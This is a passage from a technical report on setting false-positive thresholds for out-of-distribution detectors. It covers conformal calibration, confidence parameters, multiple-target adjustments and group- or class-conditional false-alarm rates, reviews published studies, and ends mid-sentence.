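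The threshold was the 97th-lowest of 100 calibration scores, which gives an average false-positive rate of 4/101, or just under 4%. In the test, the detector flagged 12 of 270 normal time steps, or 4.4%. The authors attribute the difference to the Beta law, and it is indeed far too small to need any other explanation. With only 100 calibration inputs, the realised FPR has a standard deviation of 1.9 points and a 14% chance of exceeding 6%. (The paper prints the Beta parameters as those of the share of normal inputs that pass, but Beta(4, 97) has a mean of 4%, so it must describe the share flagged.)

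The agreement between 4% and 4.4% is weak evidence for the same reason. Even if the 270 time steps were independent, 12 flags would be compatible with a realised FPR from about 2.5% to 7.5%. The steps came from just ten pedestrian trajectories, and neighbouring steps in a trajectory resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. The networks were also trained on other points from the calibration trajectories, whereas the test trajectories were new to them. This could make the calibration scores a little too low and the realised FPR a little too high.

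In the same paper, Contreras and colleagues tested the law more thoroughly on synthetic trajectories. They recalibrated the detector 3,000 times, using 100 new points each time, and tested each threshold on points from 150 further trajectories. The measured rates closely matched the Beta distribution.

A second experiment, with a larger prediction model, shows that the test has to measure false positives in the same unit as the calibration. The authors again calibrated the detector to flag about 4% of individual time steps, but this time they counted a whole trajectory as flagged if any of its steps was above the threshold. The detector flagged 869 of 6,230 normal trajectories, or 13.9%. This doesn't contradict the 4% target, which applied only to individual time steps.

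Contreras and colleagues suggest that an operator whose detector tests badly could reshuffle the training and calibration data, or add new independent data, and calibrate again. Adding data is sound because it narrows the distribution. Reshuffling until the test looks good is riskier, because the test set then helps to choose the threshold, and the false-positive rate measured on it will tend to be too low. Measuring the detector's actual rate then requires fresh ID inputs. An operator can instead limit the risk of a bad draw in advance by choosing a stricter threshold, with a confidence parameter δ that sets the tolerated risk.

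## The confidence parameter delta

The parameter δ (delta) is the chance an operator tolerates, before collecting any calibration data, that the finished detector's realised FPR will exceed α. A threshold τ computed from the calibration set meets this stronger requirement, called the calibration-conditional guarantee, if

P_cal( P_X( s(X) > τ ) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over a new ID input X with τ fixed, so it is the realised FPR. The outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set. The marginal guarantee averages over both, whereas this one limits the realised FPR to α and the probability of exceeding that limit to δ. If the 1,000 laboratories from the earlier example choose α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, about 900 or more of them should get a detector that flags at most 5% of normal images. Under the marginal rule, about 520 would.

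### One target rate, chosen in advance

The threshold is still one of the calibration scores, but a higher one. With the k-th lowest score as the threshold, the binomial formula from the previous section gives the chance that the realised FPR exceeds α. The rule keeps this chance at or below δ:

choose the smallest k for which P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k) ≤ δ.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the expected number of calibration inputs among the most anomalous 5% is 50. The chance of 40 or fewer is 8.1%, and the chance of 41 or fewer is 10.6%. So δ = 0.1 gives n − k = 40 and k = 960, nine ranks above the marginal threshold. The average false-positive rate (FPR) falls to 41/1001, or 4.1%. The chance of failure is 8.1% rather than the permitted 10% because k must be an integer. About 0.3% of calibration sets give an FPR above 6%, compared with about 8% under the marginal rule.

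| δ (n = 1,000, α = 5%) | k | Mean FPR | Chance that FPR > 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (marginal rule) | 951 | 4.995% | 48.0% |
| 0.25 | 956 | 4.50% | 21.5% |
| 0.1 | 960 | 4.10% | 8.1% |
| 0.05 | 962 | 3.90% | 4.3% |
| 0.01 | 966 | 3.50% | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 971 | 3.00% | 0.07% |

The first row shows that the marginal threshold corresponds to a δ of nearly one half. The first few ranks account for most of the reduction in δ, and each further tenfold reduction takes only five or six more ranks.

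δ is not the probability that the detector misflags an input. In the δ = 0.1 row, a new normal input triggers a flag 4.1% of the time on average, not 10% or 15%. Nor does δ describe what happens after calibration, when the realised FPR either exceeds α or doesn't. It describes how often the procedure produces a detector that exceeds α. And since both probabilities refer to the distribution that the calibration inputs came from, a small δ gives no protection against inputs from a shifted distribution. Bates and colleagues also point out that guarantees of this kind need independent calibration inputs, not just exchangeable ones.

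The safety margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. The mean FPR is roughly α − z√(α(1 − α)/n), where z is 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and 1.64 for δ = 0.05. The exact values for δ = 0.1 are below.

| n | α | Marginal k | Mean FPR | k with δ = 0.1 | Mean FPR | Chance that FPR > α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 96 | 4.95% | 99 | 1.98% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 951 | 4.995% | 960 | 4.10% | 8.1% |
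| 10,000 | 5% | 9,501 | 5.00% | 9,529 | 4.72% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 991 | 1.00% | 995 | 0.60% | 6.6% |

With 100 calibration inputs, the operator gives up more than half of the permitted false alarms. With 10,000, the loss is about a twentieth.

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, apply the same rule to conformal p-values. They keep the ordinary p-value but flag an input only if it is at most a, a cutoff stricter than α. They find a by bisection on the interval from 0 to 1. At each midpoint a, they set l = ⌊(n + 1)a⌋ and compute the rate that the realised FPR, which follows Beta(l, n + 1 − l), exceeds with probability δ. If this rate is above α, they continue with the lower half of the interval, and otherwise with the upper half. The search stops when the two ends correspond to neighbouring ranks. For n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it takes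 ten steps and ends at l = 41, so any a from 41/1001 up to just below 42/1001 gives the same threshold as k = 960.

Even with only one validation set, the marginal (average-case) guarantee still bounds the chance, assessed before calibration, of a false alarm on a future input. Reehorst and Schniter therefore go too far when they motivate the rule by arguing that this guarantee "does not apply" in that case.

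Closed formulas also exist, but they are looser. Duchi restates a bound by Vovk under which the realised rate of a plain percentile threshold exceeds α by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), except with probability δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this margin is 3.4 percentage points for every α, which is too large to be useful for a 1% target. Duchi proves a sharper bound that shrinks with α and gives 1.8 points for α = 0.05, where the exact value is about 1.0 point. The formulas show how the margin depends on n, but software can compute the binomial rule immediately, so there is little reason to set a threshold with them.

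### Minimum sample sizes and tolerance limits

The highest threshold available is the highest calibration score, k = n. It fails only if no calibration input belongs to the most anomalous fraction α of ID inputs, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The smallest usable calibration set therefore satisfies

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| α | Minimum n, marginal | Minimum n, δ = 0.1 | Minimum n, δ = 0.05 |
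|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

For small α, the minimum number of calibration inputs is approximately ln(1/δ)/α, so 95% confidence takes about three times as many as the marginal rule. This minimum is just enough for the detector to flag anything. With 59 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the detector flags only 1/60 of normal inputs on average, or 1.7%.

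A calibration-conditional threshold is a one-sided tolerance limit for the anomaly scores of ID inputs. A tolerance limit is a bound computed from a sample so that, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen share of the population lies beyond it. For example, the highest of 59 independent scores is an upper tolerance limit for 95% of the population with 95% confidence. Statisticians calculated such limits long before conformal prediction, and Bates and colleagues trace the subject back to Wilks, Wald and Tukey.

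The same count appears in Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Magesh and colleagues describe it as using multiple testing to find every function in a given collection that controls some risk, and note that its inventors used it to choose OOD thresholds. To apply it to false alarms, the analyst lists candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration scores, then tries to reject, for each one, the hypothesis that its FPR exceeds α. If a candidate flags f of the n calibration inputs, the p-value for this hypothesis is P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ f). With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a candidate passes if it flags at most 40 calibration inputs.

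The analyst can test many candidates without the usual correction for multiple tests by starting with the highest threshold, working downwards and stopping at the first candidate that doesn't pass. The FPR can only rise as the threshold falls, so an error can occur only if the first candidate whose true FPR exceeds α passes its test, which has probability at most δ. With a fine enough grid, the search ends just above the 960th-lowest calibration score. Testing gives no better threshold in this simple case, but it also covers risks for which the threshold can't be found from a single calibration score.

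### A guarantee for every target at once

The binomial rule protects one α that the operator chose in advance. Someone who looks at the calibration scores, sees that α = 0.03 gives a more convenient threshold than α = 0.05 and switches to it no longer has a failure chance of at most δ. The same difficulty arises with testing procedures whose cutoff depends on the p-values in a batch, such as those that control the false discovery rate. Both uses need p-values p*(x) that satisfy

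P_cal( P_X( p*(X) ≤ t ) ≤ t for all t between 0 and 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for all t" are inside the outer probability. A single lucky calibration set has to be good enough for every target.

An operator who wants to choose among a few targets, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, can apply the binomial rule to each with δ/3, so that the three failure probabilities add up to at most δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the threshold for the 5% target becomes the 963rd-lowest score, and its mean FPR is 3.8%.

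Bates and colleagues cover all targets by enlarging the p-values. Let U(i) be the share of ID inputs that score above the i-th highest calibration score. An input has a conformal p-value of at most i/(n + 1) exactly when it scores above that calibration score, so U(i) is the true rate behind the nominal rate i/(n + 1). These rates behave like n sorted uniform random numbers, as in the previous section, so it is possible to find limits b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, from n and δ alone, such that

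P( U(i) ≤ b_i for every i ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The adjusted p-value replaces i/(n + 1) with b_i. Many sequences of limits satisfy this condition, and they differ in where they are tight. The detector flags inputs with small p-values, so a useful sequence is tight for small i and may be loose elsewhere.

The Simes adjustment, based on a generalised form of an inequality for sorted p-values, has this shape. With m = n/2,

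b_i = 1 − [ δ × (n + 1 − i)(n − i)…(n + 2 − i − m) / ( n(n − 1)…(n + 1 − m) ) ]^(1/m).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the smallest possible p-value, 1/1001, becomes 0.0046, and 25/1001 becomes 0.038. Part of the second increase would be needed even if the rank were fixed in advance, since the limit for that single rank is about 0.031. The rest is needed because the limit must hold for whichever rank is chosen.

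The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality instead limits the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the observed and true share of scores beyond the threshold. It adds the same amount, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), to every p-value. With the same n and δ, this amount is 0.039, which is small relative to a p-value of 0.5 but 39 times a p-value of 0.001. Bates and colleagues write that DKW would raise the smallest p-value in this example above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.040. Their conclusion still holds, since 0.040 is more than eight times the Simes value.

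| n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 | 1/1001 becomes | 25/1001 becomes | Mean FPR at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal p-value | unchanged | unchanged | 4.995% |
| Binomial rule for α = 5% only | not applicable | not applicable | 4.10% |
| Simes | 0.0046 | 0.038 | 3.30% |
| DKW | 0.040 | 0.064 | 1.10% |

The Simes adjustment remains conservative however large n becomes. With m = n/2, a test at level α on the adjusted p-values corresponds to a marginal test at no more than about 0.75α, so a 5% target gives a mean FPR of at most about 3.75%. An adjustment derived from the large-sample behaviour of the scores approaches the full 5%, but its guarantee is only approximate when n is finite.

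At each rank, the Monte Carlo adjustment takes the smaller of the Simes limit and a large-sample limit. Taking the smaller limit could fail too often, so the method simulates many sets of n sorted uniform numbers and tunes the large-sample part until all the limits hold together with probability 1 − δ. This takes a few seconds for n up to 10,000 with δ = 0.1. The result nearly matches Simes for the smallest p-values and follows the large-sample curve for moderate ones. Of the four adjustments, it looks like the best default for anyone who needs validity at all targets.

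The limits also work without p-values. For any raw threshold, the operator can adjust the share of calibration scores beyond it to get an upper bound on the FPR. Bates and colleagues plot this bound against the threshold for an isolation forest, a detector that isolates unusual inputs by random splits, calibrated on 1,000 simulated points. With the sign of the scores reversed to match the convention here, the bound for flagging everything above 0.5 is less than 2.5% at 90% confidence. The bound holds even if the operator chose 0.5 after studying the plot.

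### What the extra confidence costs

A higher threshold misses more OOD inputs. For one preset α, the loss is the drop in detection rate along the ROC curve as the FPR falls, here from 5.0% to 4.1%. If the curve is concave, the detection rate at 4.1% is at least 82% of the rate at 5%, because the curve starts at the origin and never steepens. A detector that caught 60% of OOD inputs at 5% would still catch at least 49% at 4.1%. Random scores keep exactly 82% of their detection rate. A good detector usually loses much less, since its curve rises steeply at first and is already fairly flat at 5%.

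Bates and colleagues measured how much detection power the simultaneous version loses on seven tabular datasets, using an isolation forest, the Monte Carlo adjustment and δ = 0.1. They split the normal data at random into training, calibration and test sets, and one in ten test inputs was an outlier. They chose the cutoff with a procedure that targeted a false discovery rate of 20%. On two datasets the detector found almost nothing with either kind of p-value. The results for the other five are below.

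| Dataset | Mean detection rate, marginal | Mean detection rate, calibration-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The extra confidence did not reduce detections on Shuttle, but it eliminated more than three quarters of them on Digits. The procedure is probably part of the reason. Controlling false discoveries among mostly normal inputs requires very small p-values, and the adjustment enlarges those the most, by a factor of 4.6 at the bottom of the range against 1.5 at 25/1001 in the example above. Digits also had only about 1,100 calibration inputs, whereas Shuttle had 2,000. An operator with one fixed α needs only the milder binomial rule, so these losses don't indicate how many detections that operator would lose to the δ requirement.

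Hennhöfer and colleagues plot the same trade-off for their Python package on the Shuttle data. Over 20 random trials with δ = 0.1, all three adjustments they tried (Simes, Monte Carlo and large-sample) lowered the false discovery rate in the worst tenth of trials but also reduced detections. This is thin evidence, because a tenth of 20 trials is only two. The calibration scores for the plotted detectors also came from bootstrap resampling, while Bates and colleagues proved their guarantee only for a separate calibration set. In the package, δ is an optional setting, and users get marginal p-values unless they ask for the conditional version.

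### Several scores, several detectors

Magesh and colleagues extend the guarantee to one detector that uses K scores. For each new input, their test computes a conformal p-value per score and sorts them from smallest to largest. It flags the input if, for any j from 1 to K, the j-th smallest p-value is at most

αj / (K × C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The test can flag an input because of one very small p-value or several moderately small ones. The sum in C keeps the test valid however the scores depend on one another, as they must when they all describe the same input. The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. The set must be large enough that, for each score and cutoff, the realised rate exceeds 1 + ε times its mean with probability at most δ/K². There are K scores and K cutoffs, so the probability that any of the K² rates exceeds its limit is at most δ. The whole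 test then flags at most a fraction α of ID inputs with probability at least 1 − δ.

The condition is hard to meet. Magesh and colleagues use 11 scores with one of their networks and 5,000 calibration images. At α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the lowest cutoff is 0.15%, or the 7th-highest calibration score. A rate based on so few scores varies too much for the condition to hold at any δ below 1. With ε = 2, the cutoff drops to the 5th-highest score, and the condition holds for δ = 0.11. A simpler method applies the binomial rule to each score with α/K and δ/K and flags an input if any score exceeds its threshold. With the same numbers and δ = 0.1, each threshold is the 30th-highest calibration score. This method flags an input more easily when only one score is high, although the test of Magesh and colleagues can detect more when many scores are high together.

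In the experiments, the measured false-positive rate stayed within the theoretical limit for both networks and both ID datasets, sometimes close to it and sometimes far below. The calibration images came from the training portion of each dataset, so these results do not cleanly test the theorem. Combining scores improved detection. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and an FPR of 10%, the combined test on a ResNet caught between 97.0% and 98.0% of the images in each of four OOD datasets, while the energy score alone caught between 73.2% and 81.2%. Because this comparison holds the FPR equal, it does not show how much detection is lost to the δ guarantee.

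Each separately calibrated detector has its own chance of a bad calibration set. Suppose an operator recalibrates every month with 1,000 new inputs, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Each month's threshold has an 8.1% chance of giving an FPR above 5%. Over a year, the chance that at least one month exceeds the target is 64%, so a claim that all twelve months meet it would probably be false. To be 90% confident about all twelve months together, the operator has to use δ = 0.1/12 for each. This raises the threshold only slightly, from the 960th to the 967th-lowest score, and lowers the mean FPR from 4.1% to 3.4%.

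When an input counts as abnormal if any of several detectors flags it, α has to be divided too. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, studies software that tells people which changes would reverse a decision such as a refused loan, and uses OOD detectors to reject implausible suggestions. The strictest version rejects a suggestion if any of three detectors flags it. Each detector has a marginal target of 5%, and Ali notes that this gives no joint guarantee. On real test cases with a favourable outcome, the three detectors flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%. Together they therefore flag between 7.1% and 17.9% of such cases.

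Ali also writes δ = 0.05 for the target false-positive rate, which this report calls α. A reader who mistook this for the confidence parameter would think the detectors had a 95% confidence guarantee, which nobody claimed. The letter δ is not a reliable way to identify the type of guarantee in this literature, so it is safer to check how many probabilities the guarantee specifies. A calibration-conditional guarantee needs both a target rate and a confidence parameter, while a marginal one needs only the target rate.

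### When the marginal version is enough

Magesh and colleagues call conditional guarantees essential for safe deployment. Bates and colleagues are more cautious and let practitioners weigh the added assurance against the findings they may lose. The second position seems right, because every reduction in δ strengthens protection from false alarms but increases missed detections, and a missed OOD input can do more harm than a false alarm.

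The marginal rule suits an operator whose costs average out. If a company runs the same kind of detector at hundreds of sites, each with its own calibration set, its total cost depends on the mean number of false alarms, which the marginal guarantee limits. The rule also works well when the calibration set is large. With 10,000 inputs and a 5% target, the realised FPR rarely goes above 5.5%, and few applications need more precision than that. The rule also suits an operator who can collect fresh ID inputs after calibration, measure the realised FPR, and recalibrate with more data if it is too high.

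The stronger version is worth using when someone has promised a limit for one particular detector. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys an expensive set of clean examples once and uses it for all later decisions. Under the marginal rule, the company's detector could easily exceed the promised rate, and the excess can be large if the calibration set is barely big enough for the target. The binomial rule with a δ of 0.05 or 0.1 is the sensible choice here, provided the company has enough calibration inputs to meet the rule's larger minimum. The adjustments for all targets at once are worth their additional losses only if the operator intends to choose α after seeing the data or to pass the p-values on to another procedure.

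## False-positive rates within classes and groups

Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and its OOD detector flags 2% of the ID inputs in each of nine classes and 32% in the tenth. The overall false-positive rate (FPR) is (9 × 2% + 32%)/10 = 5%, so the detector meets a 5% target. But the tenth class produces 64% of all false alarms.

A small δ doesn't prevent this disparity, because δ concerns only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set. Even with unlimited calibration data, a single threshold set for a 5% overall false-positive rate would give the same class rates of 2% and 32%. A stricter threshold would lower both rates, but the tenth class would still have far more false alarms than the others.

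The overall rate also depends on the mix of classes. If the tenth class grows from 10% to 40% of the inputs and the other nine share the rest, the FPR rises to 0.4 × 32% + 0.6 × 2% = 14%, even though the distribution of images within each class has not changed. This change in the mix, called label shift, breaks exchangeability, so neither the marginal nor the calibration-conditional guarantee still applies.

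### How much classes differ under one threshold

Real networks show the same problem, usually in a milder form. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) set a single threshold to flag 5% of ID images, then measured the false-positive rate separately for each predicted class.

| Network | Predicted classes | Score | Lowest class rate | Highest class rate |
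|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 10 | Energy | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 WideResNet | 100 | Energy | 0% | 16.2% |
| Traffic-sign AlexNet | 43 | Energy | 0% | 25.0% |
| Traffic-sign AlexNet | 43 | Nearest neighbour | 0% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet DenseNet | 1,000 | Energy | 0% | 30.3% |

Some of this variation is due to chance. ImageNet has only about 50 test images per class, so even if every class had a true rate of 5%, the highest of the 1,000 measured rates would be about 16% to 20%. The CIFAR-10 range is harder to attribute to chance. With about 1,000 test images per class, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across classes, but the measured rates have a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

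Guarrera and colleagues also simulated label shift for the CIFAR-10 network by drawing random class proportions. The overall false-positive rate deviated more from 5% as the proportions moved away from their original values, but they reported a deviation of only about one percentage point. Because the overall rate is an average of the class rates, label shift can change it only slightly when those rates are close together. Label shift matters more for a network like the traffic-sign one, where an attacker could also cause many false alarms by submitting normal inputs from the class with the highest false-positive rate.

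### Why no useful detector can protect every single input

The strictest fix, limiting the FPR to α at each possible ID input, would prevent the detector from flagging any such input. Once the threshold is fixed, the detector either always flags a given input or never does, so the FPR at that input is 1 or 0. Any α below 1 therefore requires it to be 0.

Averaging over calibration sets does little to even out the false-positive rate across inputs. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, practically every calibration set gives a threshold that flags an input from the most anomalous 1% of in-distribution inputs. The marginal rate of 5% comes from flagging some inputs almost always and most inputs almost never.

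A method could avoid this by adding randomness, but then it would lose its ability to detect OOD inputs. Let x* be any OOD input, and let q be the probability that a method flags it after calibrating on n independent inputs from the ID distribution P. Now consider a second distribution, P′, that produces x* with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P. Under P′, x* is a possible ID input, so a method with a guarantee for every input and every distribution must flag it with probability at most α. But a calibration set from P′ contains no copy of x* with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in that case it looks exactly like a calibration set from P. Therefore

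(1 − ε)ⁿ × q ≤ α.

Since ε can be as small as we like, q is at most α. The method would flag any given OOD input no more often than a detector that ignores its input and flags at random with probability α.

Vovk, Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues proved related results for prediction sets. Duchi restates a version for real-valued labels and continuously distributed inputs. If the prediction set has a distribution-free guarantee at each input, then at almost every input it is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. An infinitely long set gives no information about the label, just as a detector that never flags gives no information about the input.

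The argument relies on x* being too rare to appear in the calibration set. It doesn't apply to a group of inputs common enough to appear there many times, so it is possible to limit the average FPR within such a group.

### Thresholds for groups the detector can observe

Mondrian conformal prediction gives a group-conditional guarantee by sorting the calibration inputs into groups and computing a separate conformal threshold for each. A new ID input's score is exchangeable with the scores of the calibration inputs in its group, so by the usual rank argument, the FPR in that group is at most α. To choose the threshold, the detector needs the new input's group label.

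Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, apply it to software that draws boxes around objects in an image. Their groups depend on the box's geometry, not the object's class. They use eight groups, formed by dividing each of four size levels by whether the box touches the image border. Both properties are known for every new box.

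They explain the benefit with a simulated example. Half the boxes are small and half large. The anomaly scores of ID objects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones. OOD objects score 2 higher on average in each group. A single threshold with a 5% overall false-positive rate is about 11.3 and flags 10% of the small ID boxes and none of the large ones. It catches 76% of the small OOD objects but none of the large ones, or 38% overall. Separate thresholds flag 5% of the ID boxes in each group and catch 64% of the OOD objects.

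The results were similar on real images from PASCAL-VOC, which contains everyday photographs, and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. The ranges below are false-positive rates across the groups at a nominal rate of 5%, and the detection rates are averages over two OOD datasets.

| Boxes used for comparison | VOC: FPR by group | VOC: detection rate | BDD100K: FPR by group | BDD100K: detection rate |
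|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 0.05–20.1% | 19.8% | 0–36.6% | 61.2% |
| Same size level | 2.5–6.3% | 59.3% | 3.4–36.2% | 80.7% |
| Same size level and border contact | 0.8–7.4% | 58.9% | 2.6–5.3% | 78.0% |

In the second row, separate thresholds for each box size barely changed the worst false-positive rate on BDD100K, because boxes at the border had unusually high scores and shared thresholds with boxes that mostly did not. A group-conditional guarantee covers only the groups the analyst names, and smaller groups inside them can still have high rates.

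Lee and colleagues took their calibration boxes from images used to train the object detector, so the boxes may not be exchangeable with new ones. Several boxes can also come from the same image, which makes them dependent. They therefore checked the false-positive rates on separate validation images. Across two object detectors and both datasets, the rate exceeded the target by a statistically significant amount in two of 31 groups, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. (They call this excess δ, which is unrelated to the confidence parameter.) This is reassuring for these datasets, but it doesn't replace the exchangeability assumption.

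### Thresholds for predicted classes

An operator usually cares about an input's true class, but only the predicted class is available when the detector runs. A common remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each predicted class. Guarrera and colleagues did this with plain percentiles. The conformal version replaces each percentile with the conformal rank, which guarantees that the detector flags at most a fraction α of the ID inputs that the classifier labels "dog", for example, on average over calibration sets.

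A threshold set for the predicted class "dog" controls the FPR among images the network labels "dog", which can differ from the FPR among images that show dogs. Suppose wolves are also one of the network's classes, but the network labels every wolf "dog". Among 1,000 normal images labelled "dog", 950 show dogs and 50 show wolves. A threshold that flags 5% of these images might flag 20 dogs and 30 wolves, so the FPR is 2% for dogs and 60% for wolves. If wolves then become ten times as common, the detector flags 320 of every 1,450 normal images labelled "dog", or 22%. Thresholds for predicted classes therefore protect against label shift only to the extent that the classifier is accurate.

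With these thresholds, Guarrera and colleagues report false-positive rates between 5.0% and 5.1% across classes for the CIFAR-10 network. The standard deviation across classes was 0.03 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the sampling error expected on new images. They probably measured the rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds. If so, the agreement follows from the definition of a percentile and doesn't show how even the rates would be on new images.

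The effect on missed detections varied. For the energy score, the average share of OOD images missed rose from 38% to 41% with the CIFAR-10 network and from 58% to 66% with the ImageNet network, but fell from 73% to 71% with the CIFAR-100 WideResNet. For the nearest-neighbour score on traffic signs, this share rose from 49% to 61%.

Using separate thresholds to even out false-positive rates can increase or reduce detections. With per-class thresholds, the effect depends on which classes the network assigns to OOD inputs. The CIFAR-100 network assigned most SVHN house numbers to a single class, so that class's threshold largely determined how many of them the detector caught. If ID images in that class tend to have high scores, its threshold rises and more house numbers go undetected. Separate thresholds improved detection in Lee and colleagues' experiments because OOD scores varied with box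 geometry in much the same way as ID scores.

### Testing an input against every class

It is possible to guarantee a rate for each true class without knowing the class of the new input. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, construct a set of plausible classes and treat an input as an outlier when the set is empty. In terms of p-values, the detector compares x with the calibration inputs of each class k:

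p_k(x) = (1 + number of class-k calibration inputs with s_k ≥ s_k(x)) / (n_k + 1).

Here n_k is the number of calibration inputs whose true class is k, and s_k is an anomaly score for that class, such as the distance to the class mean. The detector flags x only if p_k(x) ≤ α for every class.

Suppose the new input is a wolf. The detector can flag it only if the test for wolves rejects it, which happens with probability at most α. The other tests can only prevent false alarms. This bound holds even if the classifier always mistakes wolves for dogs, and the same reasoning applies to every other class.

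This guarantee also holds under label shift. Guan and Tibshirani model the inputs in deployment as a mixture of the known classes, in any proportions, and an unknown outlier class. As long as the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same, each class's FPR stays at or below α, and so does the overall FPR, which is a weighted average of the class rates. In the opening example, a hard class with an FPR of 5% could grow to 40% or even 100% of the inputs without raising the overall FPR above 5%.

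| Method | What the FPR limit covers | Does the limit survive label shift? |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | All ID inputs together | No |
| Threshold per observed group | Each named group | Yes, if the distribution within each group stays the same |
| Threshold per predicted class | Each predicted class | Not in general, because misclassified inputs can become more common |
| Test against every class | Each true class | Yes, if the distribution within each class stays the same |

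The test against every class can be very conservative. If all classes use the same score, such as energy, the test flags an input only when its score exceeds the highest class threshold. In the opening example, lowering the hard class's FPR from 32% to 5% would push the other nine classes below 2%, so the overall FPR would fall below 2.3%. That is less than half the permitted rate, and the detector would miss out-of-distribution inputs that a lower threshold would have caught.

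With scores specific to each class, the false-alarm rate usually falls less far below the allowed level. A normal photograph of a car is far from every animal class, so the animal tests nearly always reject it, and its false-alarm rate is close to that of the car test alone. When classes are similar, one class's test can still accept unusual members of the other, so an unusual cat may pass the dog test and not be flagged. An OOD input that resembles a cat or a dog can go unflagged in the same way.

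Guan and Tibshirani choose their scores to reduce this problem. Their ideal score for class k is the density of that class at x divided by the density of all deployment inputs at x. The ratio is low when inputs like x are more common in deployment than class k can account for, typically where outliers or other classes are concentrated. Estimating the ratio requires unlabelled deployment data. To preserve the guarantee, they either determine the score from data separate from the calibration data or build it so that it treats the new input and the calibration inputs alike.

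### Anomalies relative to their context

Some groups have no natural boundaries. A bicycle rental count that is normal at 8:00 may be unusual at 3:00, but 7:55 and 8:05 should hardly count as different groups. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) handle such cases in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* by comparing each input mainly with others from a similar context.

The simplest approach is to give nearby calibration inputs more weight when computing the p-value. But unequal weights invalidate the rank argument, and the resulting p-value has no finite-sample guarantee. Wu and colleagues restore it in two steps:

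1. For each calibration input and the new input, estimate the share of inputs in a similar context that have lower anomaly scores.
2. Use this share as a new anomaly score, and compute the ordinary conformal p-value from it.

The first step treats the calibration inputs and the new normal input alike, so their new scores remain exchangeable. The full method improves the estimates by adding the other test inputs, weighted to allow for possible anomalies among them.

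The guarantee for these p-values is still marginal. It limits the average FPR over all hours, not the FPR at 3:00. If the estimates from the first step are accurate, the rates at different hours should be similar, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Localisation improved detection in their experiments. With a 20% target for the false discovery rate and artificial anomalies in a bicycle-rental dataset, the localised method caught 57% of the anomalies using one score and 50% using another, while ordinary conformal p-values caught 26% and 38%. The observed false discovery rates were about 16% for the localised method and 15% for the ordinary one. The results support the localised method as a better detector, but neither rate measures false positives at a particular hour, so the experiments don't test whether the false-positive rate is the same at every hour.

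*Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) benchmarks the label coverage of localised and ordinary prediction sets and concludes that localisation is not enough to minimise coverage gaps between classes. On a dataset of pet breeds, localisation improved coverage for the worst class with one score and reduced it with another. An operator who needs to limit the false-positive rate for a particular class should therefore calibrate for that class explicitly.

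### The data each group needs

Dividing the calibration set makes each threshold less precise. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the realised FPR of a single detector has a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. If the inputs divide equally among ten classes, each threshold is computed from 100 of them and the standard deviation rises to 2.15 points.

Separate thresholds reduce inequality only when the groups' false-positive rates differ by more than their calibration error. They are worthwhile when one class has a rate of 32%, but not for the CIFAR-10 network of Guarrera and colleagues, whose class rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 points under a single threshold. Calibrating with 100 images per class would replace that variation with random variation of about the same size.

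Fifty calibration images per class are enough for a marginal 5% guarantee. Each class's threshold is then its 49th-lowest score, which gives a mean FPR of 3.9%. But the realised FPR for a class has a 28% chance of exceeding 5% and a 3.4% chance of exceeding 10%. With 1,000 such classes, about 280 would exceed 5% and about 34 would exceed 10%.

Fifty images also fall short of the 59 needed for 95% confidence that a class has an FPR of at most 5%. One way to get 95% confidence for all classes at once is to divide δ by the number of classes, which raises the minimum to 104 images per class for ten classes and 194 for 1,000. With 1,000 classes, this requires 194,000 calibration images, nearly four times as many as the ImageNet validation set contains, and the detector would then flag only about 0.5% of normal images on average.

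Sometimes groups overlap, as with "images taken at night" and "images of cyclists". Separate thresholds would give a night-time image of a cyclist two different limits. Duchi analyses a method that instead fits one threshold function, adding a term for each group to which an input belongs. The result is for prediction sets, but the mathematics carries over to false alarms. With d groups and n calibration inputs, the realised error rate in every group G is at most

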